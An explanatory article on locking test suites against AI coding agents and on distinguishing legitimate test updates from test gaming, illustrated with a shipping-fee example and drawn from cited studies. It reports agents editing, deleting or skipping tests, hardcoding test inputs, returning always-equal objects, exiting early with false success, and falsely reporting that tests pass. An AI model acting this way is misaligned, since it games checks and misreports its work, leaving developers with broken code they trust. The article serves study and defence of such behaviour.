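# Locked test suites and legitimate test changes in AI-assisted development

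## Why test suites are locked against coding agents

A locked test suite is a set of automated tests that an AI coding agent can run but cannot change. Developers lock tests because an agent relies on test results to judge whether its work is finished, and an agent that can edit a failing test can make it pass without fixing the program. But some tests have to change when the software does, so locking every test will eventually block an edit the developer needs.

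### Tests, assertions and regression suites

An automated test is a small piece of code that runs part of a larger program and checks the result. According to Bender's *Testing Overview*, a chapter of Google's book on software engineering, a test sets up an expected environment, calls the program, usually with a known input, and verifies the result. The line that verifies the result is the assertion, a statement that must be true for the test to pass.

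An online shop might charge 5 euros for shipping and nothing for orders of 50 euros or more. The function `fee` takes the value of an order and returns the shipping charge. Its tests assert that `fee(40) == 5` and `fee(60) == 0`. If a programmer breaks the function so that every order costs 5 euros to ship, `fee(60)` returns 5 and the second assertion fails.

Large programs accumulate hundreds or thousands of such tests, which together form a test suite. A regression suite is one that a team reruns after each change to check whether it broke something that used to work. Bender gives the example of the server behind Google's search page. In 2005 its releases had become so unreliable that at one point more than 80% of them contained bugs that affected users and had to be rolled back. The team's technical lead then required tests with every code change and had them run continuously. Within a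 year the number of emergency releases fell by half, even though the project was taking in more changes than ever. This is a before-and-after account from one team, but it explains why programmers rely so heavily on a passing suite. It also explains Bender's warning that tests are useful only to the extent that engineers trust them.

### Test results as the signal of success

A coding agent is an AI model that reads and edits a repository (the folder holding a project's files) and runs commands, repeating these steps until it judges the task done. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's agent. The software sends the user's request to the model, which either asks for a command, such as listing a folder or running the tests, or writes a closing message. If the model asks for a command, the software runs it, adds the output to the text the model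 has seen, and queries the model again. One request can take hundreds of rounds. The loop ends when the model writes its closing message, and the loop itself does not check whether that message is true.

Tests fill this gap. In Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide to the coding agent Claude Code, the company explains that Claude stops when the work looks done, and that without a check to run, the user has to catch every mistake. Given a test suite, the agent does the work, runs the tests, reads the result and keeps going until they pass. Developers can make the check binding with a script that runs the tests whenever the agent tries to finish and blocks it from finishing if they fail. (Claude Code gives way after eight blocks in a row.)

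Many developers therefore write the tests before the code, a practice called test-driven development (TDD) that long predates agents. Willison's *Red/green TDD* calls it a fantastic fit for agents and describes it as writing the tests, confirming that they fail, then working on the code until they pass. Thoughtworks' *TDD inside the agent loop* distinguishes teams in which a human defines the test scenarios, teams in which the agent writes a test and a human reviews it before any code is written, and teams that leave the whole cycle to the agent.

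Test results also shape the model during training, before any developer uses it. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes the usual training exercise, in which builders take a real bug and its fix from a public project, reset the project to its state before the fix, and ask the agent to solve the problem. They then run hidden tests on the files the agent leaves behind and reward it if the tests pass. Passing is only an approximate measure of a correct fix, and training reinforces whatever earns the reward, including tricks. Known tricks include modifying or deleting tests, writing code that recognises the test inputs, and exiting early with a status that signals success.

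### Passing the tests without doing the work

Suppose `fee` has the bug described above and charges 5 euros on every order. An agent told to get the tests passing can correct the function. It can also edit the test file to change `fee(60) == 0` to `fee(60) == 5`, delete that line, or skip the test. In each case, the test run ends with no failures.

Test gaming means making tests pass without producing the behaviour they are meant to check. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, uses the term "test-oracle tampering" for test gaming that alters the standard by which code is judged. This includes changes to tests, assertions, skip markers, and the stored data and expected outputs that tests rely on. The boundary can be hard to draw. In one of the paper's cases, an agent working on Django, a framework for building websites, recalled an instruction to leave the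 tests alone and so created a separate test file for the bug. The paper classifies this as tampering, but a scratch file that leaves every existing test unchanged may just be ordinary debugging.

Working programmers have reported plainer cases. *Agentic coding and agentic software testing go together*, a letter published by DeepLearning.AI, reports that an agent used by the author's teams modified test code to make the tests easier to pass. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) quotes a developer whose assistant, faced with failing tests, "just casually deleted my test file".

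Anecdotes like these don't show whether the agent was gaming the test or had concluded that the test was wrong. Zhong and colleagues designed their experiment to remove this doubt. They took tasks from existing benchmarks and altered the tests to contradict the written description, for instance by changing an expected answer from 2 to 3. They told the agents to follow the description and leave the tests alone. A correct program would fail the altered tests, so every pass was gaming. GPT-5, the strongest model they tested, passed more than half the tasks in one set.

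Editing the test file was only one of the methods the agents used. Some wrote code that recognised the test. In the shop example, this would mean adding a line to `fee` that returns 0 when the order is exactly 60 euros. Others returned an object that counts as equal to anything, or counted how often the test had called a function so they could return different results for the same input. None of these methods changes the test file, so making it read-only does not stop them.

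### What developers ask for, and the forms of lock

In March 2026, BeetleB, a programmer on the discussion site Hacker News, wished for a way to "freeze" the tests. BeetleB wanted to write the tests first, or have Claude write them under review, and then let Claude change the code until they passed, "with confidence that it doesn't edit any of the test files". In the replies, other users proposed every common form of lock.

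The easiest way to protect tests is a written instruction not to modify them. One commenter recommended this and, in many projects, had never seen an agent edit the supplied tests. Another thought the agent would "probably comply". But Anthropic describes the instructions in a project's rules file as advisory, and warns that Claude ignores part of the file if it grows too long.

Instead of asking the agent not to edit the tests, developers can make the test files or folder read-only. The agent can still open and run the tests, but the operating system, an isolated container or the agent's own permission settings will block any attempt to write to them. A commenter wondered how well this would work if the edit failed and the agent got no explanation.

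Developers can also hide the tests from the agent. One reply suggested keeping them on a separate server that reports only pass or fail. The agent then can't edit the tests or copy expected values into its code, but it also loses information that an honest programmer would use. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding tests lowered performance on ordinary tasks.

The remaining form of lock lets the agent edit the test files while it works, then discards those edits by restoring the original tests before the run that counts. A Hacker News commenter suggested saving the tests in version control (the system that records every past state of a project) and reverting them if the agent had changed them. BeetleB rejected this, not wanting "the mental burden of auditing whether it modified the tests". The objection is fair against a manual check but weaker against a script that restores the files every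 time, because nobody has to check for changes. Another commenter proposed comparing a digital fingerprint of the test files before and after, which detects a change without preventing it.

The idea is slightly older than the thread. *AI Can't Touch This*, a short note from 2024, describes a "lock file" feature that stopped the AI coding tool Bolt.new from rewriting chosen files. People discussing it suggested grades of protection, from "avoid changes" to "never change". BeetleB also wanted flexibility and asked for one command to remove the agent's permission to edit and another to restore it, which would allow a lock to last for the length of a task. Nobody in the thread asked what should happen if, halfway through the task, a locked test turns out to be wrong.

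### Four reasons a test can fail

Now the business raises the threshold for free shipping from 50 to 75 euros. An order of 60 euros should cost 5 euros to ship, and correct new code returns 5. The assertion `fee(60) == 0` was right for the old code, but it now fails because the intended behaviour has changed, so the test is obsolete. Bender considers this failure useful because it clearly signals that the "documentation" the tests provide is out of date.

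Obsolescence is one of four explanations a developer has to consider. The code may be wrong, as when `fee` charged for every order. The test may never have matched the requirement. If its author had written `fee(50) == 5`, the test would have been wrong from the first day, because the shop's original rule gave free shipping to orders of exactly 50 euros. Such mistakes also occur in professional work. *RoadmapBench* (2026), a benchmark of long programming tasks, has a category for tests that are stricter than the instructions warrant, and it relied on experts reading the agents' work to separate these from the agents' own errors.

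A test may also fail because its environment is unreliable. Programmers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. Flakiness can come from the code or the test itself, but participants in *A Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies* (2021) also traced it to causes outside both. One blamed a database that was short of processor time and memory. Another had seen a test fail because of a faulty batch of memory chips.

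Google tells its engineers that when a test fails, they should first find out whether the system or the test is at fault. The best available count of how often each is at fault predates coding agents. Labuschagne, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2017), in *Measuring the Cost of Regression Testing in Practice*, examined 935 failures in 61 open-source Java projects. They reran each failed build three times and classed 12.8% as flaky because the results disagreed. Judging by what developers changed to get the suite passing again, they attributed 74.1% of the remaining failures to faults in the code and 25.9% to tests that were obsolete or wrong.

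Across all 935 failures, those shares mean that the code was at fault in about 65%, the tests in about 23%, and unreliable behaviour in the rest. Someone who always blamed the code would therefore have been wrong about one time in three. These figures are rough because three reruns will miss some flaky tests, the sample covers only failures that developers resolved in the very next build, and a developer who silenced a good test would count as having maintained it.

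When tests are locked, the agent can change only the program, so it has to treat every failure as if the code were at fault. Some tools for repairing code start from a similar assumption. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila, Tait and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent at Meta that receives a failing test and produces a fix. The evaluation used 123 past failures, limited to those that a human had solved by changing the source code without changing the test files. This selection allows a clean measurement of repair skill, but it excludes cases in which the right answer was to update the test.

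Without a lock, the agent has to decide for itself whether the code or the test is wrong. *TDD-Agent* (2026), which presents an agent that writes its own tests alongside the code, describes cases where the agent changed correct code to satisfy a mistaken test and others where it discarded valid tests to suit faulty code. Together these made up less than 10% of the agent's failed cases. That share is reassuringly small, but the agent had just written those tests for the task at hand. An established suite also reflects decisions that other people made years earlier, often for reasons they never recorded in the repository.

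In the shop example, the test file alone is not enough to tell whether an edit is legitimate. While the threshold is 50 euros, an agent that changes `fee(60) == 0` to `fee(60) == 5` is hiding a bug. Once the threshold is 75 euros, the same edit is test repair, because it brings an obsolete test into line with the new rule and the test still checks the shipping fee for a 60-euro order. A read-only file blocks both edits, and an unrestricted agent can make either. To allow only the repair, a workflow needs information from outside the test file about what the business decided about shipping.

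## When existing tests have to change

The kind of change the developer asked for is one useful piece of outside information. Software engineers have a rule of thumb for which kinds should affect existing tests, but real projects often depart from it.

### Five kinds of change

In the *Unit Testing* chapter of Google's book, Kuefler argues that the ideal test never changes unless the requirements change. He divides changes to production code (the code that users run) into pure refactorings, new features, bug fixes and behaviour changes, and says that only behaviour changes should require edits to existing tests.

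Refactoring means changing the structure of code without changing its behaviour. A programmer might move the 50-euro threshold out of `fee` and into a settings file. Customers pay what they paid before, so `fee(40)` should still return 5 and `fee(60)` should still return 0. The existing tests are the evidence that prices have stayed the same, and a programmer who edits them at the same time weakens that evidence. According to Kuefler, if a refactoring seems to need a test edit, either the change has altered the program's behaviour and isn't a pure refactoring, or the test checks the code at the wrong level of detail.

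A new feature needs new tests. Suppose the shop introduces express delivery for 10 euros. The programmer adds tests for express orders. Standard orders still cost the same, so their tests stay as they are. If a standard-order test fails, the feature has probably had a side effect on standard orders.

Kuefler treats a bug as a sign that the suite lacks a test. Suppose `fee(50)` returns 5 because the programmer wrote "more than 50" where the rule was "50 or more". The tests for 40 and 60 euros still pass, so they miss the bug. The programmer corrects the function and adds `fee(50) == 0`, and the older tests keep passing. But if the suite already contains a wrong test such as `fee(50) == 5`, that test has to change along with the code.

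A changed requirement makes some tests obsolete. For example, the shop's higher threshold made `fee(60) == 0` obsolete. Kuefler warns that such changes tend to take far more work than the other kinds, because users rely on the current behaviour and the team has to coordinate with them. Updating the tests is usually a small part of that work.

Interface changes fall between Kuefler's categories. A piece of code's interface is the names, inputs and outputs through which other code uses it. If a programmer renames `fee` to `shipping_fee`, customers still pay the same price, but the test `fee(60) == 0` fails because `fee` no longer exists. Many programmers would call this a refactoring, but Kuefler reserves "pure refactoring" for changes that leave the interface alone. The test has to become `shipping_fee(60) == 0`, with the same expected value. Google (2013) similarly wrote on its testing blog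 that if a class needs an extra component when a program creates it, the test's set-up code must supply that component, but the rest of the test typically shouldn't need to change as long as users see the same behaviour.

Developers can use this classification as a starting point for deciding when to lock tests. Existing tests can in principle stay locked during a refactoring, a new feature or a bug fix. Before an interface or requirement changes, someone has to decide how to update the affected tests.

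### Why harmless changes break tests

Tests also fail when nothing the user cares about has changed. Programmers call such tests brittle. Google gives the example of an engineer named Mary, who adds a simple feature in a couple of dozen lines and then spends the rest of the day on a screen full of test failures. None of the failures reveals a bug, because each test had relied on an assumption about the code's internal structure. Google says this happens far too often and that its own engineers struggle with it daily.

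A test calls the code it checks, so renaming that code or adding an input can break the call. In *Does Refactoring Break Tests and to What Extent?* (2021), Kashiwa, Shimizu and colleagues measured how often this happens. They searched the histories of eight open-source Java projects for refactorings, then ran the tests from before each change on the code from after it. They traced which lines each test executed to match broken tests to the refactorings responsible, and checked every break by hand. The experiment involved 615,196 tests and about 22,000 hours of computing time.

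Of the 5,478 tests that exercised code affected by a single refactoring, 135 broke, or 2.5%. In all but three cases, the test no longer compiled, meaning that Java could not turn it into a runnable program. The risk depended heavily on the type of refactoring. (In Java, a method is a function that belongs to a class, and a class bundles related methods and data.)

| Refactoring | Tests affected | Tests broken | Breaks avoidable with automatic tools |
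|---|---|---|---|
| Rename a class | 32 | 10 (31%) | All |
| Rename an attribute (a stored value) | 125 | 33 (26%) | All |
| Rename a method | 276 | 25 (9%) | All |
| Add a parameter (an input) | 195 | 15 (8%) | None |
| Move a class | 567 | 41 (7%) | All |
| Change a return type | 498 | 8 (2%) | None |
| Change a variable used only inside a method | Over 2,000 | 0 | Not applicable |

For the last column, Kashiwa and colleagues repeated the refactorings with the automatic tools in IntelliJ and Eclipse, two popular Java editors. The tools updated the tests correctly after every renaming or move, which would have prevented 111 of the 135 breaks. They failed on added parameters because each test may need a different value, and somebody has to choose it. The tools need permission to edit test files, so a read-only test folder would block even the mechanical updates they can make correctly.

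One of the three tests that compiled but failed had caught a real change in behaviour. A developer of jsoup, a Java library for processing web pages, had changed the type of list a method returned, and the items came back in a different order. This fits the first of Kuefler's explanations, since the supposed refactoring wasn't pure. The project accepted the refactoring and fixed the problem only in a later change.

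The 2.5% figure probably understates how often tests break in everyday work. To identify the cause of each break, Kashiwa and colleagues excluded 6,314 tests that several refactorings had affected at once, more than they kept. Recent evidence suggests that broken tests are typically affected by several changes at once. *Finding the Pivots to Repair Broken Source-Test Evolution Using LLMs* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,678 broken tests from 15 Java projects, drawn from changes made between May 2024 and April 2026. Each test had passed on the old code, failed on the new code and passed again after a developer edited it. Of these tests, 70.9% called more than one changed method, and 77.8% came with changes to the classes they used.

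In one example, from the database Apache Druid, a developer changed 18 methods in a single commit (a saved set of changes). The broken test called two of these methods directly, but neither caused the failure. The test failed because `StubServiceEmitter`, a class it reached only indirectly, had started storing the original record of an event instead of a copy. A developer who looked only at the test and the methods it names would not have found the cause.

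Mocks can also make tests brittle. A mock is a stand-in for a real component, such as a database or a payment service, that makes a test faster and more predictable. It can also record which calls the program makes. Kuefler describes a test that creates a user account and checks that the program called the database's `put` command. If a programmer switches to another command that stores an equivalent record, the test fails even though accounts still work. If a bug deletes the record right after storing it, the test passes because the program still called `put`. A better test creates the account and then looks it up.

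Agents add mocks more often than other contributors do. In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, Hora and Robbes (2026) examined more than 1.2 million commits from 2025, in 2,168 projects written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. Among commits that touched tests, 36% of those by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the rest. Hora and Robbes identified mocks by searching for names that contain words such as "mock", "stub" or "fake", so they also counted simple stand-ins that don't check calls and are less likely to break in the way Kuefler describes. Agents may also have worked on code with more outside services to imitate. The results give a reason to expect more brittle tests from agents, but Hora and Robbes didn't measure how often the tests broke later.

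Some tests check structural details that may not matter to anyone. Holloran (2026), in *"Tests Pass" Is a Claim, Not a Fact*, describes two agents that reorganised the configuration file for a project's automated build jobs to save computing time. Renaming a job broke tests that checked the job names and dependencies in this file. Both agents had reported that the tests passed, but both changes failed within minutes on the project's build server.

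A job's name may be only a label, but a job that has to wait for another refers to it by name, so renaming one can break the other. A test that checks these dependencies can catch a real mistake, but one that only compares names will fail after any renaming, even if the dependencies still work. Holloran now requires agents that edit files defining jobs to search the tests for every job name they rename or remove. The search shows the agent which tests are affected, but the agent would still need permission to change them.

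### How often existing tests change

Developers edit existing tests far more often than Kuefler's ideal would suggest. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) covers 114,134 pull requests (proposed sets of changes) that 391 Java projects accepted between January 2025 and April 2026. Nearly 60% changed test code, and at least 30,475 (27%) modified an existing test, not counting tests that were only renamed or moved.

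Not all of these edits were necessary. Some may have made a test easier to read or added an extra check, and one pull request can combine a bug fix with a feature and a renaming. As a rough guide, Chen and colleagues confirmed that 2,678 of 5,909 changed tests, or 45%, were repairs of tests that the new code had broken. The true share may be higher, since they did not count repairs they could not reproduce. Still, 27% is a reasonable first estimate of how often a fully locked suite would have blocked part of a change that the project later accepted.

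Agents modify existing tests less often than people do. Milanese and colleagues found traces of an agent in 18,375 of the pull requests they studied. About 22% of these modified an existing test, compared with about 28% of the others. Pull requests involving agents added more than twice as many tests as they modified, while the others modified more than they added. Among pull requests of similar size within the same project, those involving agents had 50–58% higher odds of adding tests, 24–30% lower odds of modifying them, and 23–49% lower odds of deleting them.

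This pattern has several possible explanations. Developers may give agents more self-contained work, such as new features. Agents may also be following instructions to leave existing tests alone, or adding new tests beside old ones that they should have updated. Milanese and colleagues point out that a programmer can often write a new test without knowing much about the rest of the suite, but changing an old one requires understanding what it checks and why.

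Performance fixes should resemble refactorings, because making a program faster shouldn't change its results. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,262 performance fixes that agents proposed in 582 projects. The agents changed tests in 37% of them. An earlier study of human fixes found 15%, but it selected its projects and fixes differently. The 37% includes fixes that only added tests, so it doesn't show how often agents altered existing tests, which should almost never happen under Kuefler's rule.

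Some of the agents' edits to existing tests may have been justified, because the fixes didn't always preserve behaviour. Qi and colleagues reran 30 accepted fixes that had changed a test and found that 14 made the program behave differently on inputs no test covered. A developer can't safely assume that a change is a pure refactoring just because its description mentions only speed or the existing tests still pass.

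The evidence on bug fixes is harder to interpret. Kashiwa and colleagues cite a study by Tang and colleagues in which 48.7% of bug fixes would have broken the existing suite. But Milanese and colleagues cite a 2017 study of 61 Java projects by Levin and Yehudai. In half of those projects, fewer than a quarter of bug-fixing commits added or changed tests, so most fixes there arrived without the new test that Kuefler recommends. The two studies covered different projects and measured different things, and a developer who breaks a test in one commit may repair it in the next.

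A bug fix can break existing tests if their expected results include the faulty behaviour. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fix to the way the jsoup library indents web pages. The developer changed a single method, but tests in several parts of the project failed because they compared the complete formatted page with stored text that contained the old indentation.

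Another jsoup test kept passing because it removed all line breaks before comparing the pages. Shang and colleagues call a test stale if it still passes but no longer meaningfully checks the updated behaviour. The shop could have the same problem with a test that asserts `fee(49) == 5`, written to check an order just below the free-shipping threshold. After the threshold rises to 75 euros, the test still passes but no longer checks the boundary. The programmer should replace it with `fee(74) == 5`, although no failing test will prompt the change.

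Shang and colleagues assembled 314 commits from ten Java projects that changed both code and tests. They found broken tests in 54.8% of the commits, stale tests in 65.9%, and new behaviour that needed its own tests in 63.4%. About 70% of the commits involved more than one of these. Because the collection excludes commits that didn't change tests, these shares don't measure how often a code change calls for a test edit, but they show that failing tests are only part of the maintenance work. If an agent reports only the locked tests that fail, the developer won't hear about the stale ones.

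Sometimes it is right to delete an obsolete test. Milanese and colleagues cite a 2012 study of six Java programs in which Pinto and colleagues found that developers deleted failing tests more often than they repaired them. Usually the code the test had exercised no longer existed.

### Testing through stable interfaces

Teams can edit tests less often by writing tests that use the program the way its users do, which is Kuefler's main recommendation. For example, a programmer could check a money transfer system by testing its internal functions `isValid` and `saveToDatabase`, and asserting that the database contains the text `me,you,100`. Renaming either function or changing the storage format would break these tests, though no user would notice a difference. A better test gives one account 150 and another 20, transfers 100, and asserts that the balances are now 50 and 120. It still passes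 after any internal reorganisation that leaves transfers working.

The team still has to decide which interface counts as the outer one. Kuefler defines it as the interface that people outside the owning team can use. If a small helper class exists only to support one or two others, the team should test it through them. A library that serves many parts of a company should have its own tests, even when the tests of other programs already cover the same code.

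Tests can depend on internal details in less obvious ways. XP123's *Test Interface, Not Implementation* warns against adding methods to a program solely so that tests can inspect its internals, because changing those internals may force the team to rewrite the tests. It also warns against relying on behaviour that the interface does not guarantee. For example, a search function might happen to return results in alphabetical order. A test that assumes this order will fail if a programmer adopts a faster method that returns the same results in a different order.

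It also helps to write a separate test for each behaviour. Kuefler describes a function that tells customers what they have bought and warns them if their balance is low. If one test covers the whole function, a programmer who adds the warning will have to edit that test. With separate tests, the programmer adds one for the warning and leaves the other alone. In a locked suite, an agent could then add a feature and put its tests in a new file, without editing the existing ones.

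None of this removes the problem entirely. The jsoup tests that failed after the indentation fix checked output that users see, but they compared all of it, including formatting that may have been irrelevant to their purpose. The test that ignored line breaks was more robust, but for the same reason it did not detect the new layout. A team has to decide which details each test should check. Google's engineers sometimes need persuading to test through outer interfaces, because it is often easier to write a test for the code they have just finished. A team whose existing tests depend on internal details also has to rewrite those tests before locking them.

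### Adding a new interface beside the old one

When an interface has to change, programmers can avoid breaking every test at once by keeping the old and new versions side by side for a while. They call this parallel change, or "expand and contract".

Suppose the shop starts delivering abroad, so the charge now depends on the country as well as the value of the order. The programmer adds a new function, `shipping_fee(value, country)`, and makes the old `fee(60)` call `shipping_fee(60, "home")`. The existing tests still pass unchanged. The programmer then moves each part of the website to the new function, running the tests after every step. The programmer also writes the test `shipping_fee(60, "home") == 0`, which will eventually replace `fee(60) == 0`. Once nothing else uses `fee`, the programmer deletes it and its tests.

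This works well with locked tests. An agent can add the new function, write its tests in a new file and move the callers across while the old tests remain locked. Only the final deletion needs permission, and a reviewer can check it by confirming that each deleted test has a replacement and that nothing still uses `fee`.

*Behavior changes*, part of Android's guidelines for designing programming interfaces, recommends a similar approach for changes that would break existing programs. Designers should add new methods and mark the old ones as deprecated, meaning programmers should stop using them. They should not change what an existing method means. If a method began to return "false" where it used to return "true", the programs that use it would still compile, and no tool would catch the difference.

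Parallel change is less useful when the requirement itself has changed. The shop could add a second function with the 75-euro threshold and leave `fee` at 50 euros, and `fee(60) == 0` would still pass. But that test would check a rule the business has abandoned, and any page still using `fee` would give free shipping to customers who should pay. Someone has to edit or delete the old test when the new rule takes effect.

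Tests that check internal calls may break even at the first step. For example, a test that uses a mock to assert that `fee` reads the threshold from the settings may fail as soon as `fee` passes that work to `shipping_fee`. Running two versions can also defeat the purpose of the change. Holloran's agents were reorganising build jobs to save computing time, and running the old jobs beside the new ones would have used more.

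The old version may also stay in place long after anyone needs it. In *When Coding Agents Declare Victory Too Early*, Striebeck describes using an agent to convert a collection of separate functions into a class, so that the code would be easier to test. The change broke many tests, as Striebeck had expected. Instead of updating them, the agent kept refactoring and added compatibility code to keep the old functions working alongside the new class. Striebeck considered this the opposite of what refactoring should achieve, because it made the code more complex, and had to tell the agent that nobody needed the old functions. The agent then updated some of the tests but also marked failing tests as skipped.

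Striebeck's agent kept the old functions even though it was allowed to edit the tests. If the tests had been locked, keeping those functions would have been the only honest way to make the tests pass. A developer who locks the tests during an interface change should therefore expect compatibility code and plan when to remove it.

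## Telling a legitimate test change from test gaming

A developer who unlocks a test for an interface change or a new requirement has to decide whether the agent's edit is acceptable. Running the tests helps, but the decision also depends on what the test was for and what the business now wants.

### Two conditions for a test repair

Chen and colleagues define test repair for a test T that passed on a program's old version V but fails on the new version V′ because the code changed. A repair produces a new test T′ that passes on V′ and preserves the intent of T. They write this as TestRepair(T, V, V′) → T′.

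In the shop example, V gives free shipping from 50 euros, V′ gives it from 75, and T is `fee(60) == 0`. If T was meant to check the shipping fee on a 60-euro order, the repaired test is `fee(60) == 5`. If it was meant to check that orders above the threshold ship free, the repaired test is something like `fee(80) == 0`. A careful programmer would keep both assertions, which check the two sides of the new threshold.

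Running T′ on V′ checks the first condition but not the second, because a test with its assertions deleted also passes. Researchers often measure success by the first condition alone. In *Unit Test Update through LLM-Driven Context Collection and Error-Type-Aware Refinement*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) set their tool, TestUpdater, the goal of producing a test that compiles and passes on the updated code. Its tests passed in 86.7% of 195 Java cases. The researchers also instructed the tool's model to validate the new logic, but a test that didn't do so could still count as a pass.

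The same gap appears in research on tests that language models write from scratch. In *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation*, Chu, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 178 publications and concluded that feedback from compiling and running tests helps make them executable, but its effect on whether their expected results are correct varies across tasks and evaluation methods.

### Running both tests on both versions

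Developers learn more from test runs if they also run the tests on the old code. In *TESTEVO-BENCH*, Wang, Wang and Nie (2026) built a benchmark from the histories of open-source Java projects and sorted test changes by running the old and new tests on the old and new code.

The old test should pass on the old code, since otherwise it was broken before the change. It should fail on the new code, or fail to compile, since otherwise nobody needed to edit it. The new test should pass on the new code. If the program's behaviour has changed, the new test should also fail on the old code, which confirms that it detects the difference.

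The table applies these runs to the shop. The last column shows what happens if a programmer mistypes the new threshold as 85 euros.

| Test | Old code (free from 50) | Correct new code (free from 75) | Faulty new code (free from 85) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `fee(60) == 0` (the old test) | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| `fee(60) == 5` and `fee(80) == 0` | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| `fee(60) >= 0` | Passes | Passes | Passes |
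| `fee(60) == 5` | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| `fee(60) == 5` and `fee(80) == 5` | Fails | Fails | Passes |

The second row is the legitimate update, which passes on the correct new code and fails on the old. The third row is a weakened test that accepts any charge that isn't negative. A reviewer who ran it only on the new code would see it pass. It also passes on the old code, which reveals the problem, because a test of the 75-euro rule should fail under the 50-euro rule.

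Wang and colleagues use this last run to score new tests that agents write. They told the agents that each new test had to fail on the old code, but on average 17–20% of the tests in a task passed on both versions. They score updates to existing tests only by whether the tests pass on the new code, so `fee(60) >= 0` would count as a successful update.

The old-test runs also help a reviewer separate forced edits from optional ones. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues compare two ways of finding obsolete tests. The simpler method counts every test that changed in the same commit as the code it exercises, and it found 1,369. The runs confirmed that the code change had broken only 1,138 of them. Most of the other 231 edits were refinements, such as stronger assertions. If the old version of a test still passes on the new code, an edit to it needs some other justification, though a good one may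 exist, as with the stale test `fee(49) == 5`.

Even the full set of runs can miss that a new test checks less than the old one, because each run gives a single result for the whole test. In the fourth row, `fee(60) == 5` fails on the old code and passes on the new, as a legitimate update should, but it would also pass if `fee` charged 5 euros on every order. If the old test had also asserted that a 100-euro order ships free, and the agent had deleted that line while correcting the other, the runs would show nothing unusual.

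A more serious limitation is that comparing the runs assumes the new code is correct. If the programmer typed 85 instead of the required 75, the honest test fails because `fee(80)` returns 5. An agent that trusts the code may change the assertion to `fee(80) == 5`, producing the test in the last row. That test passes on the new code and fails on the old, so the runs give no reason to reject it, and a reviewer can find the error only by checking the test against the requirement.

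An agent gaming the tests can get the same four results as a programmer updating the test for the new rule. For example, the agent could change `fee(60) == 0` to `fee(60) == 5` to hide a new bug when the threshold is still 50.

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, call a test fault-enforcing if it passes on faulty code and fails on correct code. To measure how often language models write such tests, they planted faults in 145 pull requests from three Python projects, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, and kept only the faults that the projects' own tests missed. A model then wrote tests for each faulty change without seeing the correct version, and had up to six rounds to make each test pass.

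Depending on the project, 8–17% of the tests enforced the fault and only 2.4–4.8% revealed it. Between 83% and 91% of the fault-enforcing tests still enforced the fault after later project changes. These were new tests written for planted faults, so the percentages don't apply to updates of existing tests. But an agent that updates a test until it passes on the current code is under the same pressure to accept that code as correct.

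### Refactorings and the old code

When a programmer changes only the interface, the updated test should also pass on the old code, except for failures caused by the interface change itself. Suppose `fee` is renamed `shipping_fee` and the free-shipping threshold stays at 50 euros. The updated test, `shipping_fee(60) == 0`, fails on the old code only because no function has that name, so the failure is not evidence that the pricing changed.

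The reviewer can get a meaningful result by adding an adapter to the old code, in this case a function `shipping_fee(value)` that returns `fee(value)`. The updated test should then pass on both versions. If the agent had also changed the expected value, writing `shipping_fee(60) == 5`, the test would fail on the old code and reveal the change in price.

An adapter doesn't expose a weakened test, because an assertion like `shipping_fee(60) >= 0` passes on both versions, as a legitimately updated test does. The reviewer has to compare the old and new assertions, which should be identical apart from the new name.

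The comparison is also confusing when one commit both renames the function and raises the threshold, because some assertions should pass on the old code and others should fail. Splitting the work into two commits solves this, because the reviewer can then expect every updated test to pass when run through the adapter after the first commit, and only the threshold tests to change after the second.

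TestEvo-Bench excludes refactorings, so its results don't show how well agents handle a simple renaming.

### How well agents update tests

The benchmark has 509 update tasks. In each one, the agent receives the new code, the old tests, and lists of the tests to update and the methods that changed. It may edit only the test file. Google's Gemini CLI running Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best success rate, 74.6%, and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 reached 74.4%. Newer models have since replaced both models.

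Most of the failures were tests that compiled and ran but didn't pass. A developer can see such a failure and ask for another attempt, so it takes extra time but doesn't hide a bug. Reviewers have a harder time deciding which passing updates to trust.

Success also depended on the budget. The agents could spend about 3 dollars per task, and Wang and colleagues calculated success under tighter limits by counting every task that went over the limit as a failure. These figures are based on individual tests, so they are higher than the averages per task.

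| Agent and model | Tests updated at $3 per task | At $1 | At $0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.1% | 54.8% | 14.4% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.6% | 85.8% | 62.9% |

The lower figures may be too pessimistic, because an agent that knew its limit might have worked more cheaply. Wang and colleagues also report lower success on the most recent tasks, but their detailed results show this mainly for writing new tests, while success at updating existing ones was fairly stable over time.

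Agents do much worse when they have to find the affected tests themselves. Shang and colleagues asked seven combinations of agent and model to update a project's tests just after its code had changed. The agents found 53–59% of the places where developers had changed or added tests. Only 39–44% of the agents' edits matched one of these places. When the developer had changed a single test, the agents changed 3.6 on average.

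Some of the extra edits may have been useful, since a developer's choice isn't the only reasonable one, but the extra edits still give a reviewer more to check. The agents did worst on stale tests, finding about 42% of them. Shang and colleagues attribute this to the agents running the tests, fixing the ones that fail and stopping when everything passes.

Models repair more broken tests when they have better information about the failure. Chen and colleagues tested three language models on 500 broken Java tests, chosen at random from those they had collected. They varied whether each model saw the failure message, the code changes that might have caused the failure, and related code that hadn't changed. GPT-5.4 produced a passing test in 31.4% of cases from the failure message alone and in 59.2% from the changes in the affected files alone. With both, it reached 64.2%, and adding up to five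 related pieces of unchanged code raised this to 69.0%.

Showing the models similar tests from the old version didn't help, probably because those tests contained the same outdated patterns. Sending the models the result of a failed attempt did help, especially in the first round.

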